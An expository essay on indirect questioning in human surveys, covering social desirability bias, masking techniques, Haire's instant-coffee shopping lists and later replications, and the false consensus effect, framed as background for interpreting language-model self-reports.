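# Indirect questioning in human surveys and what it implies for language-model self-reports

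## Why surveys ask about other people

Indirect questioning is a survey technique for subjects people may not be fully honest about. A researcher who wants to know whether respondents cheat, drink or skip elections asks how many other people do, and treats the answers as evidence about the respondents themselves. Market researchers adopted the idea in 1950, and economists and political scientists use versions of it today.

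A language-model self-report is a statement that a language model (the type of program behind ChatGPT) makes about itself when asked about its behaviour, preferences or internal states. The term describes the form of the words and does not imply that the model has any access to the facts it reports. Researchers have begun to question models indirectly, by asking about AI systems in general, much as they ask people about their neighbours. The long experience with human respondents is therefore relevant to interpreting the models' replies.

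### Social desirability bias

Respondents tend to shift their answers towards those they know are desirable, because they want to look good to others or to themselves. Survey researchers call the resulting systematic error in self-reports social desirability bias.

Voting is a familiar example. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, while official turnout was 63% (Blair, Coppock and Moor, *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, 2020). Some of that gap may not be sensitivity bias, since keen voters may be more likely to agree to an interview and some people misremember. But researchers who have since matched individual respondents to voter files conclude that false reports account for a major part of the gap.

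Records on individuals also show the direction of the errors. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) collects studies that compare what people said with what they had done. People who had done something disreputable often denied it, while those who had not rarely said they had. The pattern reversed for creditable acts such as voting or vaccination. The size of the error varied widely. Answers in Norwegian election surveys matched the official register 96% of the time, whereas 85% of the tax evaders in a study of Ugandan firms denied evading.

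The bias is stronger when respondents have an audience. In a Norwegian experiment in 2019, which Bursztyn and colleagues also describe, researchers randomly assigned respondents to a telephone or a web interview. Overreporting of voting was 4.2% by telephone and 2.8% on the web, while underreporting was 0.3% in both. People also give flattering answers when nobody is listening, so psychologists separate two forms of the bias. Impression management means tailoring an answer to mislead an audience, as when a man who stayed at home on election day tells the interviewer he voted to avoid her disapproval. Self-deception means giving an answer that is too favourable but that the respondent believes, as when a man who thinks of himself as someone who always votes sincerely recalls a vote he never cast.

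The distinction goes back to Paulhus's *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984). He gave students several of the questionnaires that psychologists use to detect people who claim unlikely virtues, and found that the scores formed two correlated clusters, which he interpreted as self-deception and impression management. Scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose the most when people answered publicly rather than anonymously. He recommended correcting personality questionnaires for impression management but not for self-deception. Laughland, Musser and Musser explain why in *An Experiment in Contingent Valuation and Social Desirability* (1994). Several studies had found that removing the self-deceptive part made related personality measures less predictive, since an overly positive view of oneself is partly a real trait.

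Privacy should eliminate only impression management. Stocké, in *The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability* (2007), models the incentive to distort an answer as the product of three quantities: how much the respondent wants approval, how likely others are to see the answer, and how much better one option looks than another. If any of them is zero, the respondent has no reason to lie. Interviews with 150 residents of a German city about their attitudes to foreigners fitted this pattern. The model leaves out self-deception, as Stocké acknowledges, and respondents who have deceived themselves will still give the wrong answer in private.

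### Direct and indirect questions

A direct question is one about the respondent's own attitude or behaviour. An indirect question, in the sense that matters most here, is one about what other people would think or do, which the researcher puts in order to learn about the respondent or the respondent's group. The person or group in the question is its referent. A single item, on students' use of AI for coursework, could take any of these forms:

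| Form | Wording | Referent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | How often do you use AI for coursework? | None: the question is about the respondent |
| Indirect | How often do your close friends use AI for coursework? | People the respondent knows |
| Indirect | How often does the average student at your university use AI for coursework? | A campus, partly familiar |
| Indirect | How often do university students use AI for coursework? | A population, mostly strangers |

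The group a question asks about affects what information respondents can use. Bursztyn and colleagues advise naming the group exactly, because "peers" could mean friends, coworkers or neighbours. They also warn that respondents may feel that their own image is at stake when the question is about their close circle. Asking about friends draws on better information but brings back some of the embarrassment the researcher hoped to avoid.

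Indirect questions rest on two claims. The first is that respondents feel less exposed, since someone who says that the average student relies on a chatbot has admitted nothing. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), the economist Alex Imas says that people may feel bad about saying yes for themselves, but not about saying that their friends do it. The second claim is that the answer still reflects the respondent's own position. According to Quirk's, a market-research magazine, respondents "let their guard down" and unconsciously project their own motives onto the people in the question. Projection here means using one's own position as a guide to other people's. Psychologists have a related finding, the false consensus effect, in which people who make a choice estimate it to be more common than people who reject it do.

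Indirect questioning works only if respondents both relax when asked about other people and project their own views onto them. Respondents who relax without projecting give candid opinions about somebody else, while those who project but remain guarded may describe their neighbours as flatteringly as they would describe themselves.

### What an answer about others contains

Even where both claims hold, an answer about other people can reflect the respondent's own position, a stereotype of the referent that the respondent holds regardless of their own behavior, or actual knowledge of the referent from watching friends or reading statistics. The number on the questionnaire looks the same in each case.

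Imas and his colleagues Yier Ling and Alex Kale surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago and found that 60% said they used AI tools, while 90% said the average student on campus did. It is hard to tell why the two figures differ. The Hechinger Report, a US education news outlet, gives two possible explanations. Students may be hiding their own use out of shame, in which case the higher figure is nearer the truth. Or they may be overestimating their peers' use because they often see chatbots on laptop screens and hear about them in conversation, just as students often overestimate how much other students drink.

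Imas favours shame as the explanation and thinks the true figure is close to 90%, though he concedes that he has no record of actual use. His evidence is a second survey, in which the researchers showed the gap to 98 other undergraduates and asked them to explain it. Most cited shame and fear of looking incompetent. This is suggestive, but those students were giving opinions about other people's motives, so their answers are open to the same three readings as those in the first survey.

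The 60% and 90% figures may also measure different things. University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* treats them as estimates of the same quantity because respondents and their peers belong to the same population. But The Hechinger Report's account suggests that the 90% came from a yes-or-no question about the average student. If so, it is the share of respondents who believe that the average student uses AI, not the share of students who do. If exactly 60% of students used AI and everybody knew this, every respondent could truthfully say that the average student uses it. The frequency answers are harder to dismiss. The median estimate for other students was four to five days a week, while the most common answer about oneself was zero to one day. Comparing a median with a most common answer is rough, but the gap is wide.

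Students at an elite college came much closer in *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025). They estimated on average that 65.2% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 61.6% reported using it at least occasionally themselves. These students seem to have known something about their campus, although the benchmark is itself a self-report and individual guesses varied widely. Groups with more users also gave higher estimates of peer use. The paper interprets this as students picking up norms from the people around them, but projection would produce the same pattern, since a group with more users has more people who generalise from their own use.

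Political polling offers clearer evidence that people know something about those around them. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Galesic and others, in which asking people how their social circle intended to vote predicted elections more accurately than asking about their own intentions. They also cite cases in which people systematically misjudge their peers' attitudes, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance.

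### The other meaning of "indirect questioning"

Other techniques avoid this mixture by asking about the respondent but hiding the individual's answer. Survey researchers also call these indirect questioning, which regularly causes confusion. In *Proven and New Survey Techniques to Obtain Sensitive Information from Consumers*, Gregori, de Jong and Pieters use "indirect evaluation questions" for questions about other people and "response masking" for techniques that conceal what an individual said.

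The list experiment is the most popular masking technique in political science. A random half of the sample sees three harmless statements, such as liking coffee or owning a pet, and reports only how many are true. The other half sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as having used illegal drugs. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.3, the difference of 0.5 implies that half the sample has used drugs, but nobody can tell which people have. In randomised response, each respondent tosses a coin in private, answers truthfully on heads and says "yes" on tails. If 20 people in 100 say "no", all 20 must have tossed heads. About 50 people tossed heads in total, so about 30 of them, or 60%, truthfully answered "yes".

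Masking leaves self-deception untouched, because respondents cannot hide an answer from themselves. It also costs precision. In a typical case, Blair and colleagues calculate, a list experiment would need 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. (They also use "social referent" for the audience whose judgement a respondent fears, which is not the same as the group that an indirect question is about.)

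### Testing whether a question works

A question is valid if it measures what the researcher wants to measure. The most convincing test compares answers with records of behaviour, such as voter files or police records. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) distinguishes records on each individual from a known total for the population. Individual records are better because false denials and false admissions can cancel out, giving the right total by luck. For a question about other people, the researcher must also choose whether to compare the answer with the respondent's own behaviour, which tests for projection, or with the true rate in the referent group, which tests for knowledge.

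Where no records exist to verify answers, researchers can test an indirect wording on neutral questions. If the wording works by removing embarrassment, it should change answers about cheating but leave answers about, say, preferring to study in the morning roughly the same. A change in both suggests that respondents think the people they are asked about differ from them in general, or that the wording itself is influencing their answers. Robert Fisher used this check in his 1993 experiments on consumers.

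Researchers can also compare known groups, which they have independent reason to think differ. If party members and the general public show similar support for the party, something is wrong with the question. If members show more support, the answers separate high from low support, but the comparison does not establish whether the overall level is correct.

The most common test of a new question format is also the weakest. Under the more-is-better rule, researchers ask one part of the sample directly, use the new format with another, and treat whichever yields more admissions of a disreputable act as the more valid. For creditable acts such as voting, they prefer the lower figure. For disreputable acts, the rule assumes that the only false answers are denials. Suppose that 40 people in 100 have cheated, and that 20 of them admit it under direct questioning, while a new format yields 35 admissions.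 The extra 15 could come from cheaters who now admit it or from honest people who misread the instructions. A researcher who follows the rule will prefer the new format in both cases.

Höglinger and Jann showed that this can happen in practice. They had some 6,500 people in the United States play online dice games in which they could cheat to win a $2 bonus, then asked them in several ways whether they had cheated. One way was the crosswise model, in which respondents see a sensitive and a harmless yes-or-no question and say only whether their two answers match. Earlier studies had found that this technique consistently produced higher estimates. In the dice games it reduced false denials but also produced a substantial number of false admissions, and none of the masking techniques did better overall than asking directly. In the Ugandan tax study, false reports also made up a larger share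 of all admissions under a list experiment (about 18%) than under direct questioning (5%), according to Bursztyn and colleagues.

The rule can also fail because respondents disagree about what looks good. Höglinger and Jann give the example of the number of sexual partners, where social pressure may push men's and women's answers in opposite directions, so a higher figure could mean more honesty from one group and less from the other.

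A question about other people is open to one more error. Respondents who have an exaggerated picture of the people they are asked about will push the estimate up, even when nobody is hiding anything or has misunderstood the question. The 30-point gap at Chicago satisfies the more-is-better rule whether the students were ashamed of themselves or mistaken about each other. Deciding between those explanations would require a record of what the students did on their computers.

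## 1950 to 1980: shopping lists and the first "most people" questionnaires

In 1950 the psychologist Mason Haire wanted to know why many American housewives would not buy instant coffee. He first asked them, and most of the women who did not use it said they disliked the flavour.

Haire thought this was too simple. He believed direct questions bring out stock answers that respondents think are respectable and likely to satisfy the researcher. He suspected the women said "flavour" in place of reasons they were unwilling or unable to give.

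### Haire's shopping lists

He turned to projective tests, which came from clinical psychology. The psychologist shows a person something ambiguous, such as an inkblot, and asks her to make sense of it. In theory, she has to fill the gaps from her own mind, and so reveals feelings she would not put into words if asked about them. *Consumer Research with Projective Techniques* (France, 2024) describes tests ranging from finishing a sentence to inventing a story about a picture. "Projection" in this clinical sense is broader than using one's own position to estimate other people's.

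Haire's ambiguous object was a grocery list. Anderson (1975), in *List Valence and Haire's Shopping List Projective Technique*, reprints the two versions. Both had a pound and a half of hamburger, two loaves of Wonder bread, a bunch of carrots, a can of Rumford's baking powder, two cans of Del Monte peaches and five pounds of potatoes. The lists differed in the fifth item, which was Nescafé instant coffee on one and a pound of Maxwell House ground coffee on the other.

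Fifty married women read each list, and neither group knew that another version existed. Haire told them to project themselves into the situation until they could more or less characterise the woman who had bought the groceries, and then to briefly describe her personality and character. He picked out the main traits in the descriptions and counted how many women had mentioned each.

| The shopper is... | Maxwell House list | Nescafé list |
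|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 4% | 48% |
| A poor planner | 12% | 48% |
| Thrifty | 16% | 4% |
| A spendthrift | 0% | 12% |
| A good wife | 16% | 4% |
| Not a good wife | 0% | 16% |

Everything else on the lists was the same, so Haire attributed the whole difference to the coffee. Instant coffee saved labour, and American culture in 1950 disapproved of housewives who saved labour. On this account, the women avoided instant coffee because of what it implied about a wife, and their complaint about flavour was an excuse.

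The six rows are less independent than they look. In a 1960 critique, Hill thought that several of them reflected a single judgement about whether the woman planned ahead. Robertson and Joselyn pointed out in 1974 that the two coffees differed in brand as well as type, so some of the contempt may have been for Nescafé in particular.

Haire tested his explanation in a second experiment. If the trouble with Nescafé was that it was a short cut, then adding another short cut to both lists should spoil the reputation of the Maxwell House shopper. It should do little further harm to the Nescafé shopper, whom respondents had already condemned. He gave the original lists to 75 women each. Two further groups of 20 read the same lists with an invented product, Blueberry Fill Pie Mix, added to them. Anderson gives the results for the women whose answers Haire counted:

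| The shopper is... | Maxwell House (72 women) | Nescafé (74) | Maxwell House and pie mix (20) | Nescafé and pie mix (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 11% | 62% | 25% | 40% |
| Not economical | 17% | 32% | 30% | 35% |
| Poor in personality and appearance | 39% | 53% | 35% | 40% |

Haire concluded that the pie mix had lowered respondents' opinion of the Maxwell House shopper until she was "virtually indistinguishable" from the Nescafé shopper. Respondents did think her lazier, as he predicted. But contrary to his theory, they thought the Nescafé shopper less lazy with two short cuts in her basket than with one, and they thought better of her personality too. Anderson argues that the pie mix may have become the item that mattered most, which would explain why the two shoppers who bought it looked so alike.

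Both arguments are based on small samples. In groups of 20, the 25% and 40% who called the shoppers lazy were five and eight women.

### A motive or a reputation?

Haire believed that each woman's description revealed something about herself, but she may have been reporting what people generally thought of instant-coffee users. A woman who really disliked the taste and a woman who drank Nescafé every morning could both have known its reputation as the lazy housewife's coffee and written that down. Her answer would then be a stereotype, as defined in the last section, and would not show why she did or did not buy the product.

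Later writers have tended to describe the study in this second way, which is a more modest claim than Haire's. Soley (2010), in *Projective Techniques in US Marketing and Management Research*, says the finding was about the impressions women formed of other women from their purchases. France treats the study as a way for managers to learn how people perceive a product.

A woman who expects her neighbours to think her lazy for buying instant coffee has a reason not to buy it. Showing that women acted on this reason takes evidence about what they bought, and Haire collected a little. In a further part of the study, an interviewer looked in respondents' pantries, and women who kept instant coffee described the Nescafé shopper more favourably than women who did not. So the descriptions were not just a common opinion that everybody repeated. But the comparison does not show whether the opinion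 or the coffee came first. A low opinion of instant-coffee drinkers may have kept some women from buying it, or women who already drank it may have thought well of people like themselves.

In 1957, Westfall, Boyd and Campbell asked about coffee without disguising the question. They gave housewives 19 short descriptions of women, such as "the poorest cook you know", and asked whether each woman made coffee by one of the regular methods or used instant. According to Anderson, the answers broadly agreed with Haire's except on thrift, where the pattern reversed and respondents associated instant coffee with the thrifty housewife.

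Anderson calls this direct questioning, but it was direct only about the stereotype. The housewives were still talking about other women, and nobody asked whether they feared looking lazy themselves. The 1957 result does show that the image of the lazy instant-coffee drinker was no secret, because housewives stated it when asked. Haire's opening question missed it by asking about the coffee rather than the people who drank it. This is fairly strong evidence for the reputation reading, since a hidden motive should have been harder to uncover by asking so plainly.

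The ambiguity matters much less when researchers want to know the respondent's opinion of another group. Soley describes a 1958 study in which Rogers and Beal interviewed Iowa farmers about groups such as agricultural scientists. The farmers were vague and embarrassed when asked directly. When the researchers instead showed them pictures of people from different social groups meeting one another, the farmers offered criticism as well as praise, and those who spoke well of the scientists were quicker to adopt new farm practices. The farmers' remarks were evidence of what they thought of scientists, and the researchers could check them against how quickly the farmers had adopted the practices.

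### The same list twenty years later

If the women of 1950 were describing a reputation, later descriptions should change as the reputation did. Convenience foods had become ordinary by the late 1960s, and several researchers reused Haire's lists to see whether the result still held.

The first was Jagdish Sheth, who carried out three studies of coffee drinking in the north-eastern United States in 1966 and 1967. He made two small changes to the shopping lists, using a better-known baking powder and regular instead of drip grind Maxwell House. Respondents still described the two shoppers differently, but the gaps were much smaller than Haire's, and only one of the six traits, laziness, showed a statistically significant difference. In *Projective Attitudes Toward Instant Coffee in Late Sixties*, Sheth still judged the technique useful, partly because it sometimes revealed things the researcher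 had not expected.

In 1968, Webster and von Pechmann repeated the original study as closely as they could, writing to Haire for details. They found no significant difference between the two shoppers on any of the six traits, and their respondents thought less of both shoppers than Haire's had in 1950. They attributed this to the age of the list. Some items now looked old-fashioned, and it had none of the convenience foods a normal basket would include. Several of Sheth's respondents had remarked, without being asked, that the items seemed dated.

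Arndt repeated the experiment in Bergen, Norway, in autumn 1971. He replaced Rumford's and Maxwell House with local brands and, after complaints in a pilot test, changed the quantities of carrots and potatoes. The descriptions yielded 19 traits, and the two shoppers differed significantly on one, being a spendthrift. If Arndt used the conventional 5% threshold, about one significant result in 19 would be expected by chance even if there were no real differences. He concluded that Norwegian women had come to accept convenience foods, and that Haire's general approach still worked but his list had "lost its sharp edge".

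These results fit the idea that respondents were describing a reputation, since the reputation had faded. They also fit Haire's reading, because private guilt about short cuts could have faded over the same years. The replications also cannot separate a change in attitudes to coffee from the effect of using an old shopping list. A basket that looked unremarkable in 1950 looked peculiar in 1968, and respondents may have been reacting to that.

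Another set of figures suggests that by the mid-1970s there was little left for indirect questions to uncover, at least among younger women. Anderson had 67 married women in university housing rate foods for desirability on a scale from one to seven. Instant coffee averaged 3.4 and regular ground coffee 3.7, both a little below the neutral point.

### The other groceries

If people interpret each item on a list in the light of the others, a difference between the two sets of descriptions need not come from the coffee alone. Haire had assumed it did, because only the coffee differed. The psychologist Solomon Asch had published evidence in 1946 that people do interpret items this way. He showed people the word "aggressive" in two lists of personality traits, once with "active" and "helpful" and once with "lazy" and "unhelpful". Nineteen out of 20 judged that it meant something different in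 the two lists. Haire ran into the problem in 1950, in a study with Grunes that asked students to describe a factory worker from a list of traits. The students had trouble describing the man because "intelligent" clashed with "works in a factory", although the researchers had not set out to study that trait.

Hill applied the point to the coffee experiment. He suspected that the baking powder, which came just before the coffee and suggested home cooking, made the Nescafé look worse by contrast. In 1968 he gave 100 women who did not use instant coffee one of two Nescafé lists, Haire's original or a version with salt in place of the baking powder, and classified their descriptions of the shopper as positive, neutral or negative. Contrary to his expectation, the shopper looked worse on the list with salt, so the baking powder had apparently improved her image.

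As Anderson points out, Hill's scoring had some odd features (he counted a large family as a positive sign and a small one as a negative). But exchanging one cheap ingredient for another changed the descriptions, which is a problem for Haire whichever way they changed. Hill thought designs like Haire's were valid provided the researcher first measured how people felt about every item on the list.

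Robertson and Joselyn tried to repair the method in 1974. They removed brands and quantities, gave every respondent both test lists with an unrelated list in between, and replaced the written descriptions with tick-boxes. They chose items they thought carried little emotional content, but didn't measure this. Their test product was apples, and including them changed the answers on only one of the six traits, concern for others. Apples may well have been too innocuous to show whether the repairs worked.

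Anderson deliberately varied the rest of the list. He had women name and rate foods, then used the ratings to build lists of six foods. The desirable list had chicken, milk, grapes, eggs, whole-wheat bread and tomatoes. The undesirable list had instant potatoes, toaster pastries, canned lima beans, canned macaroni and cheese, anchovies and pigs' feet. A third list was meant to be neutral. He added one of two test products to each list, either sirloin steak, which women rated 6.5 out of 7, or beef kidneys, which they rated 2.1.

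Sixty married women took part, 20 for each kind of list. Each woman saw her list once with steak and once with kidneys, with a longer shopping list in between to hide the similarity, and rated the shopper on eight scales. On three scales, the effect of the test product depended on the other foods on the list. When those foods were desirable, the women rated the kidney buyer as fonder of cooking, more industrious and thriftier than the steak buyer. There was no reliable difference between the two shoppers when the other foods were undesirable.

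Anderson explains this by the work it takes to cook kidneys. In his account, they suggest a skilled and patient cook when the rest of the basket is good fresh food, but look like one more bad choice next to pigs' feet and toaster pastries. He proposed this after seeing the results, so it is a conjecture. The important finding is that the effect of kidneys depends on the rest of the list, and that finding does not rely on his explanation.

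The experiment has its own weaknesses. The respondents were mostly in their twenties and lived in one university's married housing, and five of the eight scales showed no such interaction. Women in a preliminary test had rated the neutral list 3.8, close to the midpoint of 4, but women in the main experiment rated it 2.2, well towards the undesirable end, so Anderson relied on comparing the two extreme lists.

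Anderson (1978), in *The Validity of Haire's Shopping List Projective Techniques*, concluded that the method may not be a valid way to find out what people think of the users of a particular product. This objection goes further than the dispute over motives, because it applies even if Haire's result is read only as a measure of reputation. The 48% who called the Nescafé shopper lazy were judging a list that also included baking powder, carrots and five pounds of potatoes, and a researcher who chose other groceries might have found a much smaller gap, or none.

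Academic marketing researchers in the United States later nearly stopped using projective techniques, as Soley found in a search of the literature from 1988 to 2008, although commercial researchers kept using them. Soley thinks the academics gave them up too hastily, and argues that projective tests are more reliable than their critics claim. France thinks they can help by suggesting hypotheses, which researchers can then test on larger samples by other methods.

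### Asking about "most people"

Researchers have to code written descriptions before counting them, and the number of people who wrote "lazy" is hard to compare with other survey results. A questionnaire item about what most people would do yields a percentage without coding, and researchers can compare it with the result of asking respondents the same question about themselves.

In *Comparison of Data Gathered on Sensitive Questions*, Guy Begin and Michel Boivin (1980) compared three ways of asking 1,266 students about three very sensitive hypothetical situations. They used a direct questionnaire, randomised response and a form that asked about "most people". The direct questionnaire and randomised response gave similar rates of endorsement, but the "most people" form gave much higher ones.

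Begin and Boivin judged that randomised response and direct questioning came closer to the truth than the "most people" form, which the more-is-better rule would have favoured. They reasoned that randomised response guaranteed the students' confidentiality and that direct questioning gave about the same result. They concluded that the "most people" form measured a different concept.

The first half of that argument is weaker than it must have seemed in 1980. Randomised response does not make everyone honest. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues, in a meta-analysis covering 35 years of research on the technique, pooled six studies in which the researchers knew that every respondent had done the thing in question. Under randomised response an average of 38% still failed to report it, compared with 42% in face-to-face interviews. Two methods can therefore agree closely and both be far too low. The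 true rates among Begin and Boivin's students could have been well above what the direct questionnaire and randomised response indicated, and the "most people" figures could, for all the agreement between the other two, have been nearer the mark. (Since everyone in the six studies had done the act, they could not reveal false admissions of the kind that Höglinger and Jann found.)

The second half holds up better, and it does not depend on the first. A student who endorses a statement about most people is expressing a belief about the majority, so the rates can differ without anybody lying, as with the Chicago question about the average student. Students may also have had too low an opinion of others.

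The situations were hypothetical, so none of the three figures could be checked against actual behaviour. The comparison also used only very sensitive questions, with no neutral ones that could have shown how much of the gap was due to embarrassment.

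## 1977 to 1994: how people use themselves to estimate others

Begin and Boivin could tell that a question about "most people" measured something other than the students' own positions, but not how much of those positions remained in the answers. Psychologists studying everyday judgement worked on that problem in the 1970s, though not to improve surveys. Katz and Allport had already reported in 1931 that students who admitted to more cheating expected more of it from other students.

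### Choosers and refusers

Ross, Greene and House (1977) tested this tendency in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. They gave 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a man outside a supermarket reveals that a crew has filmed the reader praising the shop, and asks permission to use the film in a television commercial. In another, a driver caught speeding notices mistakes on the ticket and can either pay $20 by post or contest the charge in court. Each student estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then said which they would choose themselves.

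Everyone who read the supermarket story estimated the share of students who would sign. If their own preferences had no bearing on the estimate, students who would sign and students who would refuse should have given about the same average. Those who would sign estimated 75.6% on average, while those who would refuse estimated 57.3%.

Hypothetical choices have no consequences, so the researchers also tested a real one. They first asked 104 students to imagine that an experimenter wanted them to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". They then made the same request for real to 80 other students, who could refuse and still get their course credit.

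| Option | Share who chose it | Choosers' estimate | Refusers' estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the release for the commercial | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 |
| Write term papers individually, not in groups | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% | 21.5 |
| Pay the speeding fine by post | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 |
| Vote to cut back the space programme | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% | 8.9 |
| Wear the sandwich board (imagined) | 52% | 61.4% | 30.4% | 31.0 |
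| Wear the sandwich board (real request) | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% | 29.2 |

The gap appears in every row, and it was about as large for the real request as for the imagined one. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave the same stories to language models.

The name "false consensus" is a little misleading, because people who show the effect need not overestimate how many others agree with them. Of the students who read the term-paper story, 80% preferred to write individually, and those students guessed on average that only 67.4% of their peers would. They still showed the effect, because the students who preferred group papers guessed an even lower percentage. Ross and colleagues define the effect by this difference between the two groups. Someone who would walk a tightrope between two skyscrapers can know that few people would join him and still show the effect,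 if he thinks the choice less odd than other people do.

A longer questionnaire covered 34 of the respondent's own traits, habits and opinions, and the gap went in the predicted direction on 32 of them. The two groups' estimates differed by about 3 percentage points on average for five everyday activities, such as playing tennis once a week, and by about 13 for five personal problems. Students who often thought about dying guessed that 44.0% of college students did so, compared with 25.6% among those who did not. The larger gap on personal problems is encouraging for indirect questioning, because private troubles are what survey researchers most want to learn about. The gap may be larger there because students can see who plays tennis but have little besides their own case to go on when estimating how many others think about dying.

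Ross and colleagues suggested several causes. People mix with others like themselves, so the cases they know are a biased sample. Their own choice also comes to mind more easily than the alternative. And a short story leaves gaps that readers fill differently. A reader who imagines a friendly film crew will expect to sign and expect others to sign, while one who imagines a pushy crew will expect neither. Psychologists call this last cause *differential construal*. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) supports it, finding that the effect tends to be larger on items that leave more room for interpretation. Part of the gap on a vague survey question may therefore come from respondents interpreting the question differently.

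Students who would refuse to wear the sandwich board also drew strong conclusions about the personality of someone who would wear it, and much weaker ones about someone who would also refuse. Students who would wear it drew about equally strong conclusions about both. Haire's housewives may have done something similar when those with no instant coffee in their pantries judged the Nescafé shopper more harshly.

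### One's own choice as evidence

Ross and colleagues treated the gap as a bias, partly because two groups that give different estimates of the same number cannot both be right. The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that two people can reason correctly from different evidence and reach different answers. He repeated the argument in *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999).

Dawes argued that a person's own choice is evidence about other people's choices, just as one chip drawn from a bag of red and blue chips is evidence about the rest of the bag. If two people are estimating the proportion of blue chips, and one draws a blue chip and the other a red one without seeing each other's, the first should now give a higher estimate than the second. If one draw gave no reason to change an estimate, neither would the next, and even a sample of 100,000 chips would be uninformative.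 To the objection that nobody is a random sample of one from their own point of view, Dawes answered that a student's own choice is no less informative about Stanford students than the choice of the previous student through the door.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, work through the arithmetic. Start with complete ignorance, so that every composition of the bag from 0% to 100% blue is equally likely (statisticians call this a uniform prior). The best estimate before any draw is 50%. A blue chip makes the bluer bags more likely, since such bags yield blue chips more often. The probability that the bag is exactly 80% blue rises from about 1.0% to 1.6%, while the all-red bag drops out altogether. Averaging over all the bags with their new probabilities gives an estimate of 2/3. The general rule is

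*estimate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)*

where *n* is the number of observations and *k* the number that came out blue, or "yes".

With no other information, somebody who would do a certain act has one observation, a "yes", and should estimate that (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 2/3, of people would do it. Somebody who would not do it has one "no" and should estimate 1/3. The justified gap is therefore 33 points, slightly more than the 29 to 31 points in the sandwich-board studies, so by this standard the students' estimates were quite sensible.

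The standard is generous, though, because Stanford students already knew something about one another. Suppose the same two people have each also seen 10 others say yes and 10 say no. Counting their own choice, the one who would do the act now has 11 yeses in 21 observations and should estimate 12/23, or 52.2%. The other has 10 in 21 and should estimate 11/23, or 47.8%. The justified gap is now about 4 points. A person's own choice is always some evidence, but it should affect their estimate less as they get other evidence.

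Dawes also gives a small example in which using one's own answer improves accuracy. Three people answer two yes-or-no items. Two of them say no to the first and yes to the second, and the third person does the reverse, so the true shares of "yes" are 1/3 and 2/3. If all three ignore their own answers and guess 1/2 for both items, every guess is off by 1/6 and the average squared error is 1/36, or 0.028. If each person instead guesses 5/9 for the item they endorsed and 4/9 for the other, the two in the majority are off by 1/9, the third is off by 2/9, and the average squared error falls to 2/81, or 0.025. The person in the minority does worse than by guessing 1/2, but nobody knows beforehand who that will be.

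The economist Christoph Vanberg reaches the same conclusion with a different argument in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*. In his model, each player receives a private signal, such as a taste or a view of what is fair, which fully determines what the player does. The signals tend to agree because they have a common source. Suppose each signal matches that source with probability 0.8. Two players then receive the same signal with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so a rational player expects another player to act as she does 68% of the time. Beliefs and behaviour are correlated in this model even though beliefs don't influence behaviour.

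How much weight people should give their own attitudes depends on whom they are estimating. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, had subjects predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average graduate-school peer or their own spouse. He then calculated the weight on their own attitudes that would have made their predictions most accurate. Of those predicting consumers, 63% had relied too much on their own attitudes, compared with 16% for peers and 24% for spouses. Overall, 65% of the subjects would have predicted better by relying on themselves more, partly because they had trouble identifying other information about the group and using it consistently. Dawes adds that the business students' attitudes ran opposite to those of consumers, which would explain why projecting onto consumers served them badly.

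### More projection than the evidence supports

Krueger and Clement accepted that some projection is justified and asked whether people project too much. In their first experiment, 122 undergraduates at Brown University said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry", and then estimated what percentage of adults would agree with each. For all 40 statements, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than students who disagreed.

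The researchers tried to eliminate the difference by warning some students about the bias, showing others the correct percentage after each estimate, and doing both for a third group. None of this reliably reduced projection. Projection also remained when the researchers controlled for how desirable each statement was, so it was not a side effect of students' tendency to attribute desirable qualities to themselves and to everyone else.

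The students' estimates also tended to err in the direction of their own answers, which Krueger and Clement took as a sign of excessive projection. Dawes is wary of that kind of evidence. If two people each weigh five random students to estimate the average weight on a campus, each one's error will tend to lean towards their own sample, though neither has done anything wrong. Projection also accounted for nearly all of the little accuracy the Brown students' estimates had. The correlation between estimated and true percentages was only 0.07, and it fell to 0.01 once the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers.

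A second experiment avoids this difficulty by pairing each respondent's own answer with somebody else's. Each of 97 students responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and then saw the response of another student, supposedly drawn at random. A student who agrees and sees that the other disagrees has the same evidence as a student who disagrees and sees that the other agrees, so both should estimate that about 50% of people agree. The first group estimated 58.9% and the second 47.2%. Overall, the students' own answers moved the estimates by 21 points and the other person's by fewer than 10. When asked to guess the other student's estimate, the students assumed that the other student would project too.

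The third experiment gave students much more evidence. Krueger and Clement described the Stanford sandwich-board study to 222 students, who estimated how many people had agreed to wear the board. The students then imagined meeting one participant, then three, then 20, all of whom had agreed. Before any meetings, students who would have worn the board gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would not. After 20 meetings the gap was still 14.9 points, but Krueger and Clement calculate that a student's own choice, as a single observation, should by then make a difference of about 4.5 points.

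The starting gap of 20 points is smaller than the 33 that complete ignorance would justify. The students relied too heavily on themselves only after they learned about others. Their estimates rose as the number of participants grew, but by much less than the evidence warranted. After 20 agreements out of 20, the estimate should be above 90% under the rule, but the two groups gave 66.7% and 51.8%. In a separate group of 97 students, who imagined drawing 20 blue chips in a row, estimates reached 83.6%. Some of the difference may reflect reasonable doubt that 20 people met by chance are a fair sample, but that doubt would not explain why the students kept relying on their own single answer.

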